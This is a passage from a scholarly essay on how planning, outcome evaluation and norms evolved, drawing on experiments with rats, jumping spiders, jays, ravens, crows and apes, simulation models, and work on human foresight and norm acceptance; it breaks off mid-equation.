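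Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine inferred that bodily needs influence planning through felt pleasure. On their view, the system a rat uses to plan has no direct access to the body's needs. Hunger makes food more pleasant, the rat feels this pleasure, and it then treats the food as a goal worth working for.

The experiments support most of this account. They show that eating a food in the new state produces some signal that updates the food's value, but they don't show that the rat feels anything. The rat would behave the same way if an unfelt signal rose whenever it ate while hungry and it stored the signal's strength. To support the claim that the feeling is needed, researchers would need a case where the signal was the same but the feeling was absent, and the animal failed to learn. Nobody knows how to set this up in rats, because the usual evidence that a rat feels pleasure is also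 evidence of the signal.

People can report what they feel, and psychologists have found that the values people use to make choices routinely overestimate how good the results will feel. In *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, Robson and Samuelson (2011) start from this finding and argue that evolution may have separated the values used in choice from the feelings that follow because this leads to better choices over time. A gap between them is compatible with Dickinson and Balleine's view that an animal learns a food's value by enjoying it, since the stored value can differ from the next experience. But it counts against the simpler idea that choices follow the pleasure they will bring.

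### Does a value have to be felt?

Some theorists give feeling a larger role. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka connect the origin of consciousness with a flexible form of learning in which an animal can give new value to almost anything it perceives or does. The philosopher Walter Veit argues that feeling helps animals deal with trade-offs in living and reproducing. On this view, a rat can compare a meal with the danger of a stoat because it feels pleasure at one and fear of the other, and one feeling can be better or worse than another even when their causes have nothing in common.

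One objection is that a brain can compare numbers without feeling them. The agents in Batali and Grundy's simulations used evaluations to choose and learn, and we don't need to assume that they enjoyed anything. If a rat's brain represents a meal as 3 and the danger as −5, a circuit that adds the two will keep the rat away from the food. A feeling would do no better unless it also came in amounts that the brain could compare, and then the choice would depend on those amounts rather than on the feeling itself.

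Ginsburg, Jablonka and Veit could reply that animals use feeling to make these comparisons, even if a computer could make them another way. Similarly, birds fly by flapping their wings, although aeroplanes don't. This claim is easier to defend, but a common scale in the brain doesn't establish it. In people, activity in the ventral striatum varies with the value of money, food, pain and social reputation, and this activity could occur with or without feeling.

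The best evidence that emotion matters to choice comes from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Robson's survey describes an experiment in which participants drew cards from four decks. Two decks gave small gains but came out ahead overall, while the other two gave larger gains but occasional huge losses. Healthy people began to favour the good decks before they could explain why, and changes in their skin's electrical conductance showed a bodily reaction against the bad ones. The patients had no such reaction, and kept choosing the bad decks even after they understood why those decks were bad.

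Robson takes this to show that an emotional response is necessary for choosing well, at least in situations like this one. The patients do seem to have predicted the outcomes correctly without this affecting their choices as it normally would. But the experiment measured changes in the skin, not feelings. The healthy participants chose well before they knew the reason, so they may have felt vaguely uneasy, or the bodily signal may have guided them without their feeling anything. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that emotion guides choice as a bodily process than that it does so as a feeling.

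Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025), in *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness*, ask whether machines need some of what animals have in this respect. They define "experiential awareness" as the ability to identify a here and now, to distinguish the present from the past, and to include oneself in one's model of the present. The term doesn't refer to felt pleasure or pain, and they take no position on whether this ability involves any inner feeling.

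Sritriratanarak and Garcia start from the fact that brains use some of the same circuits to perceive and to imagine. Older circuits trigger automatic reactions to danger, so a rat that imagined meeting a stoat might freeze or flee when no stoat was there. To plan safely, it needs to turn off or weaken these reactions while it imagines, so its brain must keep track of what is real. They conclude that animals need experiential awareness to reason about the future, but that machines don't, because engineers can build them without the inherited reactions.

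The first half is a plausible account of a problem evolution had to solve, though it rests on a formal model rather than an experiment. The second half goes too far. A machine that plans must also keep its record of the present separate from its predictions, or it will act on things that haven't happened. In the model, the planning machine represents itself in the present and in each predicted future, which nearly meets the paper's own definition of awareness. A machine can, however, do without the switch for holding back old reflexes.

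In their model, the planner gives each predicted state a number, its value, and takes the action that leads to the highest one. The argument doesn't depend on the machine or the rat feeling these values. We also can't tell from a planner's ability to rank outcomes whether a system that did have feelings would matter morally.

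## In which lineages did this arise, and when?

Fossils preserve very little about how brains worked, so biologists have to infer when animals began to compare possible actions from the species alive today. If two species share an ability, they may have inherited it from a common ancestor, or each lineage may have evolved it separately.

### Dating an ability from living species

In *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, Bennett (2021) uses three conditions to infer that an ability arose in the early members of a group such as the mammals. Species across the group, including those whose ancestors branched off early, should have the ability and rely on the same inherited brain structures for it. Animals outside the group should lack the ability or produce it with different structures. The ability should have been useful to the group's early members,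 given how they probably lived.

Two lineages can independently put the same inherited part to the same new use, so a shared structure doesn't prove that their common ancestor used it that way. Birds and bats both fly with modified front legs, but their last common ancestor had no wings. Biologists often settle such cases by parsimony, preferring the history that needs the fewest evolutionary changes.

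Suppose that mammals and birds can compare routes in advance but lizards, turtles and crocodiles can't. The closest living relatives of birds are crocodiles, followed by turtles, lizards and then mammals. Separate origins in mammals and birds would require two changes, while a single origin in their common ancestor would require four, one gain and three losses. Two separate origins are therefore the better explanation. But if turtles and crocodiles also had the ability, both histories would require two changes, and if lizards had it too, a single origin would require only one.

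The answer can therefore depend on animals that researchers have hardly tested. The count also treats gains and losses as equally likely, although a complicated ability is probably easier to lose than to evolve. If a loss counted for less than a third as much as a gain, the count would favor a single origin even in the first case.

### Did mammals begin it?

Bennett proposes that vicarious trial and error, rats' habit of looking back and forth at a fork, began with early mammals. Rodents, monkeys and humans all do it, especially when a decision is hard. In rats it involves the neocortex, the six-layered outer part of the brain, which only mammals have. Early mammals were probably small, nocturnal insect-eaters that lived in trees and had to avoid much larger reptiles. They would have benefited from working out a route before they moved, because a leap to the wrong branch is hard to reverse.

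In *Five Breakthroughs*, Bennett suggests how the neocortex might represent alternative actions and their outcomes. It normally builds a model that explains signals from the senses, but the model can also generate its own signals without them. At a fork, different parts of the anterior cingulate cortex make conflicting predictions about where the animal will go, and the conflict makes the animal stop. The region then triggers simulated paths via the hippocampus, and the sensory cortex fills in what the animal would find on each. The basal ganglia, a much older set of structures, evaluate the results, and the animal moves when a simulated path leads to a large enough release of dopamine. This scheme includes options, outcome predictions and evaluations, but it is a proposal about how these regions work together rather than an experimental finding.

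Many fish can find a goal from a new starting point. On Bennett's account, they can do this with cached values, so the ability doesn't show that planning arose much earlier. The fish stores a score for each place it could swim to next, and its map gives it the direction. If a current pushes it off course, it can still head straight for the place with the highest score without imagining the journey.

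The weakest part of the hypothesis is the evidence from non-mammals. Bennett knew of no published tests for vicarious trial and error in these animals, so he calls the hypothesis tentative. He also dates learning from unchosen actions to early mammals, and again found no tests in other animals. If nobody has watched how lizards behave at forks in a path, for example, the absence of reports is weak evidence that they don't use vicarious trial and error.

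The evidence from rats is also mixed. Bennett writes that hippocampal damage makes them look back and forth more, as if trying to simulate the paths and failing. But Bett and colleagues found that rats with this damage looked back and forth about as often as undamaged rats.

Bennett accepts that birds may plan their foraging, but he thinks their brains have changed too much to be used as evidence about the ancestor they share with mammals. The mammalian neocortex has six layers of cells and a turtle's cortex has three, while the bird region most often compared with the neocortex has its cells in clusters. This is good evidence that birds and mammals evolved much of their present neural machinery separately, but their common ancestor may still have been able to compare options with something simpler.

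### Seeing further on land

Malcolm MacIver and his colleagues emphasise eyesight instead. In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) estimate that vertebrates' visual range grew about a hundredfold when they began to move onto land, around 380 million years ago. An animal that can see 100 times as far in every direction can see a million (100³) times as much space, the figure given in *Neuroscience needs evolution*. A fish that notices a predator a second before it strikes can only react, but with 100 seconds' warning it would have time to consider where to go.

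Mugan and MacIver tested this idea with a simulated prey animal on a 15-by-15 grid. The prey had to reach a safe cell at least 14 moves away before a predator caught it. The predator chased the prey 75% of the time, moved at random otherwise, and averaged one and a half times the prey's speed. The prey knew the layout of the grid and how the predator chose its moves.

When the prey planned, it simulated its own moves and the predator's replies, took a step, and then planned again. At the highest setting it examined 5,000 simulated states before each step. That was enough to look about six moves ahead, since four directions give 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences of six moves. When the prey acted from habit, it picked a route that had previously got a planning prey to safety and followed it to the end, wherever the predator went. It became more likely to pick a route again if that route had kept it alive.

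To imitate open water, Mugan and MacIver left the grid empty and let the prey see between one and five cells ahead. Prey that planned survived more often when they could see further. But at every range, prey that acted from habit survived about as often as those that planned most extensively, with no statistically significant difference. Successful prey nearly always kept to the edge of the grid, which they could do from habit alone.

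To imitate land, they let the prey see any distance unless an obstacle was in the way, and generated 200 layouts with different amounts of clutter. They measured clutter by its entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of cells that contain an obstacle. Planning clearly beat habit at entropies from 0.4 to 0.6, where about 8% to 15% of the cells contained obstacles. In this range, the prey could hide behind obstacles and change its route in response to the predator's movements. With fewer or more obstacles, the difference was not significant, because the successful routes were again much alike. Planning also lost its advantage when Mugan and MacIver limited sight to five cells or fewer in the layouts with the most varied routes.

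They then matched their layouts to real habitats by comparing how the gaps between obstacles were distributed. Planning did significantly better than habit in layouts that resembled land, and the advantage came from those with a savanna-like mix of open and closed patches. It did not do significantly better in layouts that resembled coral reefs or patchy coastal seabeds, though the coastal result was close to significance (p = 0.07). Only obstacles limited the prey's view, so this comparison tested the effect of layout and not how water limits sight.

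Mugan and MacIver's simulations give a plausible reason why planning would be more useful on land, but they compare planning with a very weak form of habit. Prey that acted from habit couldn't respond to the predator once they had set off. Prey with cached values could respond without planning, by storing a score for each move in each combination of their own position and the predator's. On an empty grid this would take 225 × 225 × 4 = 202,500 scores, and the prey would need new ones for each layout, so planning might still work better in unfamiliar places. A simpler rule, such as keeping an obstacle between themselves and the predator, might also work well. The simulations showed that a fixed route fails when a predator can cut it off, but they didn't show that prey need to predict outcomes.

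### Why lizards matter

The two hypotheses are less opposed than they seem. Mugan and MacIver think planning probably began in less hurried situations, such as when an animal that relies on smell enters new territory and works out a path around a predator's den. They suggest that warm-blooded animals did this first and that planning around moving predators or prey came later, in patchy landscapes where the animals could see far. Bennett supports his own hypothesis with simulations in which planning was barely useful in water.

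The main problem with emphasizing eyesight is that land vertebrates had long-range vision more than 100 million years before mammals appeared. Many living reptiles see well, yet Mugan and MacIver acknowledge that there is less evidence that reptiles plan than that they have mental maps. They suggest that reptiles may lack the brainpower to plan, because the number of possible sequences of actions multiplies with every step.

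Osvath and Johansson (2024), in *A short natural history of mental time travels*, give more weight to this limit. Mammals and birds have at least 20 times as many neurons as reptiles of the same size, and use about 20 times as much energy. On their account, warm-blooded animals needed far more food, and a brain that could simulate where to find it brought in more energy than it used. They think mammals and birds evolved this ability separately.

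Having 20 times as many neurons would not by itself let an animal look much further ahead. Suppose a lizard with four possible moves at each step could check 64 sequences, enough to look three steps ahead. If the number it could check rose in proportion to the number of neurons, a mammal of the same size, with 20 times as many neurons, could check 1,280, enough for five steps. Two extra steps could matter in a chase, but the calculation suggests that more neurons are only part of the explanation. An animal also needs a way to ignore most of the sequences.

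A devaluation test with two actions and two foods would be a suitable test of planning in lizards. Success would count against both the claim that simulation began with mammals and the claim that it needs a warm-blooded animal's brain. Failure would be much less informative, because it would fit all three accounts.

### Spiders that take detours

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, often by a roundabout path on which they lose sight of the prey. According to *Extended spider cognition*, experiments by Tarsitano and Jackson showed that they plan these routes. *Scene analysis in the natural environment* describes a test in which a spider on a pedestal could see two trays, each at the top of a bent metal rod, with prey in one of them. The spider looked around, climbed down and walked to the rod that led to the prey, even when it first had to go in the opposite direction.

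*Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) describes a stricter version that Cross and Jackson published in 2016. From the top of a tower, a spider could see two boxes, one containing lures made from dead spiders and the other pieces of leaf. A separate walkway led to each box. Once the spider had left the tower, the experimenters removed the lures and the leaves, so it could no longer find its way by looking at the prey. Each spider had only one trial and had never seen the apparatus before. Even so, 251 spiders chose the correct walkway and 15 chose the wrong one, a success rate of 94%.

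Cached values can't explain this, because neither walkway had ever led the spider to food. The simplest mechanism that could explain it is an inborn way of looking, in which the spider's gaze might follow the walkway back from the prey to the ground, and the spider would then remember that spot and walk to it. The spider would have linked a route to its result before taking the route, which is a modest kind of outcome prediction. But it would not need to represent the other walkway as an option, and since only one box held prey, it would not need to decide which result was better.

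Other experiments show that *Portia* remembers what it saw. In one, spiders saw a lure for 30 seconds, then a shutter hid it for 90. They were less likely to attack if the lure had been changed to a different species or colour while hidden, but not if it had only been turned to face another way. In another, spiders were less likely to complete a detour if the number of prey had changed from one to two, or from two to one, while they were climbing. A spider comparing payoffs should not be deterred by finding more prey than it expected, so this looks more like detecting a mismatch than evaluating an outcome.

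Cross and colleagues argue that *Portia* is one of Dennett's Popperian creatures. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* offers some support for starting from that assumption. Jumping spiders have relatively large brain centres for learning and memory, and *Portia* hunts many kinds of prey that behave in different ways. These facts make complex cognition more likely, but they can't show that a spider uses it to choose a walkway.

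A better test would put prey in both boxes, with the spider's preferred kind in only one. If the spider follows its gaze back from the first prey it notices, its choice should depend on where it looked first. If it compares the outcomes, it should choose the walkway to the preferred prey regardless of where it looked first.

*Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* argues that both abilities came from a common ancestor. It reports that 15 species of spider-eating jumping spider passed a route-choice test, and takes this as a sign of working memory, the ability to keep information in mind for a short time. But even if working memory has a single origin, spiders and mammals could have separately evolved the ability to use it to compare options. The spiders' success therefore doesn't show that comparing options dates back to their last common ancestor with us,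 around 600 million years ago.

### Birds, bees, fish and octopuses

Outside the mammals, birds are the best candidates for having this ability. Mugan and MacIver describe birds of prey that use trees for cover and block a fleeing animal's likely escape route. A hawk could do this by learning that waiting near a gap in the trees often leads to a catch, so it may predict the prey's movement without comparing actions of its own. A bird that seems to plan a route between feeding places could be flying each time to the nearest one it remembers as good. Experiments in which jays and ravens prepare for the future are harder to explain without a comparison of alternative actions, and they bear on what humans added to this ability.

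A honeybee that returns from a patch of flowers dances to indicate where the patch is. To do this, the bee needs to remember the direction and distance and have a fixed way of turning them into a dance. Bennett considers this ability reflexive, unlike the way people talk about absent things. Bees can also learn to choose the larger of two objects, but a cached value attached to "larger" would be enough to explain this.

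Some fish find shortcuts, which they could do using a map with scores attached to places. Groupers hunt with moray eels, which Mugan and MacIver count as one of the rare exceptions to the reactive hunting that is usual under water. A grouper could learn to do this through reward if it caught more food when an eel was nearby.

Octopuses may be harder to reconcile with the emphasis on eyesight. When an octopus sees food behind a transparent barrier, it usually reaches straight for it several times before going around. The failed attempts might simply weaken the urge to go straight ahead until another movement takes over. Cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, have also passed memory tests in which they had to report something they had no reason to memorise. A fading trace of the earlier event might be enough to pass these tests.

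Mugan and MacIver consider cephalopods and jumping spiders the invertebrates with the best evidence for planning, and note that both have unusually sharp vision. But water limits how far even sharp eyes can see. If an octopus did compare its options, an animal would not need to see a long way through air to benefit from planning.

### New uses for old circuits

In *Evolution of behavioural control from chordates to primates* (2022), the neuroscientist Paul Cisek starts with feedback loops that keep an animal in a good condition. A hungry animal with food nearby eats, which reduces both its hunger and the food. If there is no food nearby, it searches elsewhere. A threat interrupts both eating and searching. In Cisek's account, evolution kept extending these loops further into the world, and he does not look for a single moment when planning appeared.

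All vertebrates have a tectum, a structure in the midbrain. Small, prey-like objects activate a tectal circuit for approach, while large, fast-approaching ones activate a circuit for escape. Each circuit must also select a direction. If one prey animal is 30° to the left and another is 30° to the right, averaging the two directions would send the predator between them, so the approach circuit has to select one. But when an animal is escaping and has several threats or obstacles to avoid, averaging the directions that avoid them can help it find a clear path.

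These circuits are very old, and they resolve competition between possible movements without predicting the outcome of each. *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* concludes that the basic layout of the vertebrate nervous system was already in place when the ancestors of lampreys, which are jawless fish, split from ours. Cisek dates this split to over 500 million years ago. The use of dopamine to signal how much food an animal is getting is older still. Soon after the split, the cerebellum began to predict the sensations that an animal's own movements would produce. But these predictions are about an action already under way, and the animal may be unable to make them for an action it is only considering.

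If Cisek is right, the parts of this capacity evolved at different times, so asking when the whole capacity arose may be misleading. Bennett draws on Cisek's work and also thinks that new abilities depend on older circuits, but he treats simulation as one breakthrough with many uses. On his account, a species that simulates routes should also be able to relive past events and learn from what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Cisek describes parallel systems for different activities, which makes it less surprising if an animal looks ahead when foraging but not when fleeing. Researchers could compare these expectations by testing the same species in several activities.

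The psychologist Michael Tomasello described stages of agency in *The Evolution of Agency* (2022). *Zhuangzi and collaboration in animals* summarises them as goal-directed agency in vertebrates generally, intentions in mammals, and rational agency in apes. We can't tell from the label "goal-directed" alone whether a reptile would pass a devaluation test. Tomasello's second stage matches Bennett's date for simulation, but Tomasello places the next major change in apes, whereas Bennett places one in early primates. He thinks primates were the first in our lineage to prepare for needs they did not yet feel. His only evidence that other mammals do not do this is one study, in which squirrel monkeys anticipated being thirsty and rats did not.

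*Evolutionary foundations of social identity* argues that abilities found in all living great apes probably came from their common ancestor, because they are unlikely to have evolved several times in a short period. The paper includes planning for future goals and monitoring one's own uncertainty among these abilities. The inference is reasonable if all the great apes have them, but apes have had mixed results in tests with forked tubes and cups, so it is unclear how well they represent alternatives.

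*Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* argues that there is no good reason to begin with reptiles, as it understands Tomasello to do, because many fish and invertebrates behave in sophisticated ways. Assigning a stage to a whole class of animals can also hide variation within the class. Cross and colleagues describe two populations of one *Portia* species in the Philippines, one from a rainforest with many kinds of prey spider and the other from a mountain pine forest. The rainforest spiders relied more on trial and error, both when hunting and when escaping from an island in a tray of water, a problem they were unlikely to have met before. If two populations of one species can differ like this, a test of one kind of lizard can't show what reptiles in general can do, let alone what their ancestors could do 300 million years ago.

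## What did humans add?

A person who has just eaten lunch can plan a dinner for next month and think about what to cook if a guest turns out to be allergic to nuts. In *The Evolution of Foresight* (2007), the psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis argued that only humans can do this. On their account, humans imagine future scenarios by recombining the people, places, objects and actions they remember, with no fixed limit on the combinations. Other animals prepare for the future in narrower ways, as a squirrel does when it buries nuts.

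The older Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, named after the psychologists Norbert Bischof and Doris Bischof-Köhler, is the more specific claim that only humans can act for a need they don't yet feel. A lion that is full, for example, wouldn't hunt to avoid being hungry tomorrow. A single good experiment could refute this hypothesis but not the claim about open-ended scenarios, because an animal might be able to plan tomorrow's breakfast but nothing else.

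### Breakfast for scrub jays

*Bird-brained jays can plan for the future* (Yong, 2008) describes how Caroline Raby and colleagues tested eight western scrub jays in 2007. The birds went without food overnight and then spent two hours of the morning in one of two rooms, only one of which ever contained breakfast. After three mornings in each room, the jays received whole pine nuts in the evening and could store them in either one. They stored three times as many in the room without breakfast. In a second experiment, one room offered peanuts for breakfast and the other dog kibble, and the jays tended to store in each room the food it usually lacked.

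The jays had never stored food in these rooms before, so they couldn't have learned from reward where to put it. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth told Science News, in *Bird Plans*, that these were the first results in any animal that "unambiguously" met the criteria for planning. But she also suggested a simpler explanation, that jays may tend to store each food where they haven't found it before. This would spread their supplies and limit what a thief could take from any one place. A jay could do this by remembering where it had found each food, without predicting where it would be hungry.

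Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*, designed an experiment in which these explanations predicted different behaviour. Jays visited three rooms in rotation while the food alternated daily between peanuts and macadamia nuts. On its three visits to one room, a jay found peanuts, then macadamias, then peanuts, so it could expect macadamias next time. A jay that planned ahead should store peanuts there, while a jay that compensated for past shortages should store macadamias.

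The jays did neither. Each seemed to prefer storing a particular food and to spread it over the rooms regardless of what it had found there. A second experiment, with only one food, supported neither explanation. The first experiment is weak evidence, though, because the six jays stored only 62 items, and two birds stored 44 of them. The rotation may also have been too hard for the jays to follow. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* reports that Raby's result also failed to replicate in another species, the Canada jay.

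Other experiments test the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis more directly by feeding jays one food until they no longer want it. The jays still stored that food if it was going to be scarce later. However, Amodio and colleagues point out that the experiments had several rounds of storing and recovering food, so from the second round the birds could have repeated whatever had worked in the first. *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (Brea, Clayton and Gerstner, 2023) showed that a model with hunger, learning from reward and a memory for past storing could reproduce 28 experiments on food-storing birds without simulating the future. Jays may well plan, but planning isn't needed to explain any published experiment.

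### Apes that keep tools and ravens that keep tokens

Storing food is a specialised habit, so success at it might not extend to other tasks. Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *Apes Save Tools for Future Use*, tested apes on a task they don't perform by instinct, teaching bonobos and orangutans to get a reward from an apparatus with a tool. Later they blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose from the right tool and three useless objects before it left for a waiting room. The ape could return after an hour, or after 14 hours in another version, and use whatever it had taken. The apes chose the right tool more often than the 25% expected by chance.

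In a control experiment, an ape received the reward for bringing back the tool but didn't have to use it. Two new apes brought it back on only 2 of 16 trials. Mulcahy and Call concluded that the other apes had planned to use the tool and hadn't merely learned that carrying it led to food.

Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, gave five ravens similar tasks. One task required dropping a stone into an apparatus to release food, and the other required trading a bottle cap, the token, to a person for food. Four ravens took part in each task, though one dropped out of the later stone tests after finding a way to open the apparatus without a stone. The ravens always chose among several objects, which in two of the experiments included a less attractive piece of food that they could eat at once.

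| Delay before the object became useful | Food among the choices? | Chose the stone | Chose the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | No | 89% | 99% |
| 17 hours | No | 94% | 100% |
| 15 minutes | Yes | 74% | 73% |
| None | Yes | 100% | 100% |

All the ravens chose the useful object on their first trial in each task, before they could learn that saving it led to a reward. They also chose it more often when they could use it immediately, which Kabadayi and Osvath took as evidence that they considered how long they would have to wait for the reward. If they chose the object only because it was attractive in itself, the delay should have made no difference.

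### Lind's ravens without foresight

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, showed that a model with no picture of the future could produce much the same pattern. It stores a value v for taking an action towards an object and a value w for each object or situation:

v ← v + α(u′ + w′ − v)

w ← w + α(u′ + w′ − w)

Here u′ is the inborn value of whatever comes next, w′ is its learned value, and α is the learning rate. The second rule allows the model to solve these tasks because a situation that regularly comes before food acquires value, and this value can then reward the action that led to the situation.

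A raven learning to exchange a token picks it up, meets the person, hands it over and gets food. In Lind's simulations, α was 0.2 and the food was worth 6, so the first exchange raises the value of meeting the person from 0 to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. Because meeting the person now has value, the value of picking up the token begins to rise on the next trial. If we ignore the small penalties Lind assigned to actions, it rises from 1 to about 5.98 over the 35 exchanges the real ravens had in training. Five unrewarded tries with a useless object lower the value of taking that object from 1 to 0.33.

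The model chooses each action with a probability proportional to eᵛ. With one token and three useless objects, it picks the token about 99% of the time on the first test, almost exactly as often as the ravens did. The length of the delay hardly matters, because the token keeps its value until the person arrives and the model doesn't have to represent the future exchange.

Lind's model also did better without the delay, because every choice then led to food. In the delayed tests, a raven chose an object, waited, and then took it again to use it, so only every second choice led to food. The simulated birds were less successful with the stone than the real ravens, and more willing to take the token when food was on offer. But these differences can't show that the ravens were planning if we don't know how much they valued each food or what they had learned beforehand.

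Lind explains the ape control in a similar way. The first apes had often used the tool to get food, so it had acquired a high value, while the new apes were rewarded for bringing it back but not for using it. *Great apes can defer exchange* concedes that the chimpanzees and orangutans in its own experiment might likewise have picked a token because training had made it attractive.

In an earlier reply to critics, Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures beyond what an animal can currently sense, in areas where it has no special predisposition. Lind points out that his model meets this definition even though it can't represent alternative outcomes, which is a good reason to want a stricter one. The ravens made choices that served a future goal, but they may have relied on cached values rather than predicting what would happen.

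A devaluation test could help show whether ravens predict outcomes. Researchers could train ravens to earn one food with the stone and another with the token, and then, away from the apparatus, make one of the foods unpleasant. A raven that predicts outcomes should leave behind the object that earns the unpleasant food, whereas a raven that behaves as in Lind's model would still choose it.

### Crows that had to remember the problem

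*New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) addressed the associative explanation with a different test. The team included researchers from both sides of the debate and preregistered its design. They taught crows to use a stick, a stone and a hook, each in a different device, so that all three tools had led to food. A crow then saw one of the devices for a minute. Five minutes later, in another compartment, it chose among five objects, and ten minutes after that it could return to the device.

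The crows learned this sequence with the stick and its tube. In the test they saw the other two devices, so a crow that chose the tool that had been rewarded most would take the stick and fail every time. Only four of the nine crows reached the test. One chose correctly on 9 of 10 trials, two on 7, and one on 3, while guessing would give about 2.

This is stronger evidence than the earlier studies provided because the best tool depended on what the crow had seen. But a crow that remembered the platform might reach for the stone because it had learned to associate the two in training, without predicting what it would do with the stone later. Boeckle and colleagues accept that they can't completely rule this out. They suggest visibly removing or destroying the device after the crow has seen it. A crow relying on association would still take the stone, while one that considers the future should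 choose a piece of apple instead.

According to *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, the best evidence for planning in other animals now comes from birds of the crow family. Corballis himself later argued for continuity between humans and other animals, partly because of hippocampal replay in rats, though replay needn't represent a plan. The successes of jays and crows are stronger evidence against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, though not decisive. They reveal little about open-ended scenarios, because each experiment involves one kind of problem and often a lot of training.

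Children don't start with the full human ability either. Boeckle and colleagues cite an experiment in which children under five saw a problem and then chose between two objects that had both been rewarding before. The children remembered the problem but picked the useful object only about half the time.

### What language could contribute

Words such as "might", "if" and "not" let people describe a scenario as possible without treating it as fact. Someone who says "it might rain, but it might not" has stated two incompatible outcomes, and can prepare for both by packing a raincoat and sunglasses. Language could explain why people do better than apes in the forked-tube task, but the ability to represent two possibilities might also come first, and children might learn what "might" means only once they have it.

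Language also makes scenarios easy to recombine. With 40 words, ten each for people, actions, objects and places, a speaker can describe 10,000 different events, most of which nobody has seen. Grammar lets one scenario contain another, as in "if she thinks I'm leaving, she'll sell the house". This is close to the open-ended ability that Suddendorf and Corballis had in mind.

People may not need words each time they think ahead. Varley and Siegal (2000) described a man who could reason about causes and about what other people believed, even though brain damage had left him unable to understand or produce most sentences. His case suggests that such reasoning doesn't always consist of silent sentences, but language may have helped him develop these abilities, since he had learned it long before the damage.

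The third benefit is that a person can learn from others which actions are available and how they turned out, without having to imagine either. This includes actions that killed the people who tried them. Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) gives the example of bitter manioc, a root containing compounds that release cyanide. Tukanoan people in the Amazon scrape, grate, wash and boil it, and leave part of it to stand for days before baking it. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but the remaining poison can do harm over many years. A cook who relied on her own predictions might therefore sensibly skip the other steps and slowly poison her family.

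A cook who follows a recipe gets a good option from other people, and perhaps an evaluation of it ("this is the proper way"), but no accurate prediction of what a different method would produce. Other people's knowledge can therefore replace prediction as well as extend it.

### From what is better to what one ought to do

Believing there is a proper way to cook involves more than preferring one meal to another. A rat that ranks three pellets above two has evaluated its options, but it hasn't judged that it ought to choose three or that another rat would be wrong not to. A person can predict that keeping all the meat from a shared hunt would benefit her most, want to keep it, and still think she ought to give half away.

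The philosopher Allan Gibbard's *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) gives an account of this kind of judgement that distinguishes internalising a norm from accepting one. Someone who has internalised a norm tends to behave and feel as it requires, perhaps without being able to state it. Someone who accepts a norm is also prepared to support it in open discussion and to be guided by the conclusions. Gibbard thought that some other animals internalise something like norms, but that acceptance depends on language.

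The norms a person accepts can conflict with the norms that have them in their grip. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, many participants obeyed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks. Gibbard suggested that while they obeyed, they accepted that hurting the stranger was wrong, but were in the grip of another norm, which was to cooperate with the person in charge.

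Gibbard thought the capacity to accept norms evolved because discussion helps people coordinate. Suppose two hunters have 100 pounds of meat and each insists on 60. If they fight, they might spoil most of it and end up with 20 each. If they had talked beforehand and accepted an equal split, each would have 50. The agreement works only if it influences what they do once the meat is in front of them. The example shows a plausible benefit of accepting norms, but it isn't evidence of how the capacity arose. Accepting a norm also doesn't mean believing that one's group follows it, because a person can argue that the whole group is wrong.

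The psychologist Michael Tomasello gives shared work more importance in *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016). Early humans who depended on partners to get food came to recognise how each role had to be done, whoever did it. A partner who let the prey escape had failed by a standard they both shared. Later, as groups grew, people extended such standards to every member. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* likewise connects joint goals in early humans with the ability to communicate with and understand a partner.

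Children's behaviour partly supports this account. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, showed young children how to play a new game and then had a puppet play it differently. Three-year-olds often protested and told the puppet how the game should go, although its mistake did them no harm. This shows that the sense of a shared standard appears early, but these children had already spent three years among adults who corrected them. We can't tell from the experiment when such standards began in our ancestors.

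Kristin Andrews (2020) argues in *Naïve Normativity* that other animals may have a simpler sense of "how we do things around here", without language or explicit rules. On this view, an ape could have norms if it learned its group's ways and responded when others departed from them. In one experiment, captive chimpanzees looked longer at films of chimpanzees killing an infant than at control films that included hunting and fights between adults. They may have looked longer because they saw the killing as a violation, or because it was unfamiliar.

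Evidence that chimpanzees intervene for others would be more revealing. In *No Third-Party Punishment in Chimpanzees* (2012), Riedl, Jensen and colleagues let chimpanzees remove food from a thief's reach. Dominant chimpanzees did this when the thief had taken their own food, but not when it had taken another chimpanzee's. Andrews can fairly reply that punishment by bystanders is only one way to maintain a norm, and social pressure probably does maintain shared patterns of behaviour in some animal groups. But there is no comparable evidence that any animal other than humans argues about whether a pattern is the right one.

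### Options that values have already sorted

Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, found signs that people begin evaluating actions before they finish listing their options and predicting the outcomes. They described people facing various problems and asked participants which actions were possible. Participants were more likely to call immoral or irrational actions impossible when they had to answer quickly than when they had time to reflect. For example, a man who needs money for a train ticket could steal it, but people may not at first see theft as something he can do.

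Hurried participants may instead have read "possible" as "acceptable", as people often do in conversation. For example, "You can't say that" usually means that it would be rude to say it. So the result alone doesn't show that the immoral action was missing from the options they considered.

Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2020), in *What Comes to Mind?*, avoided this problem by asking people for the first thing they thought of. When they asked about everyday quantities, such as how much television a person watches in a day, the answers reflected both what participants thought was average and what they thought was ideal. In a further experiment, which controlled how common and how good different amounts were, the pattern resembled this rule:

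P(x) ∝ p(x) × exp[V(x)/τ]

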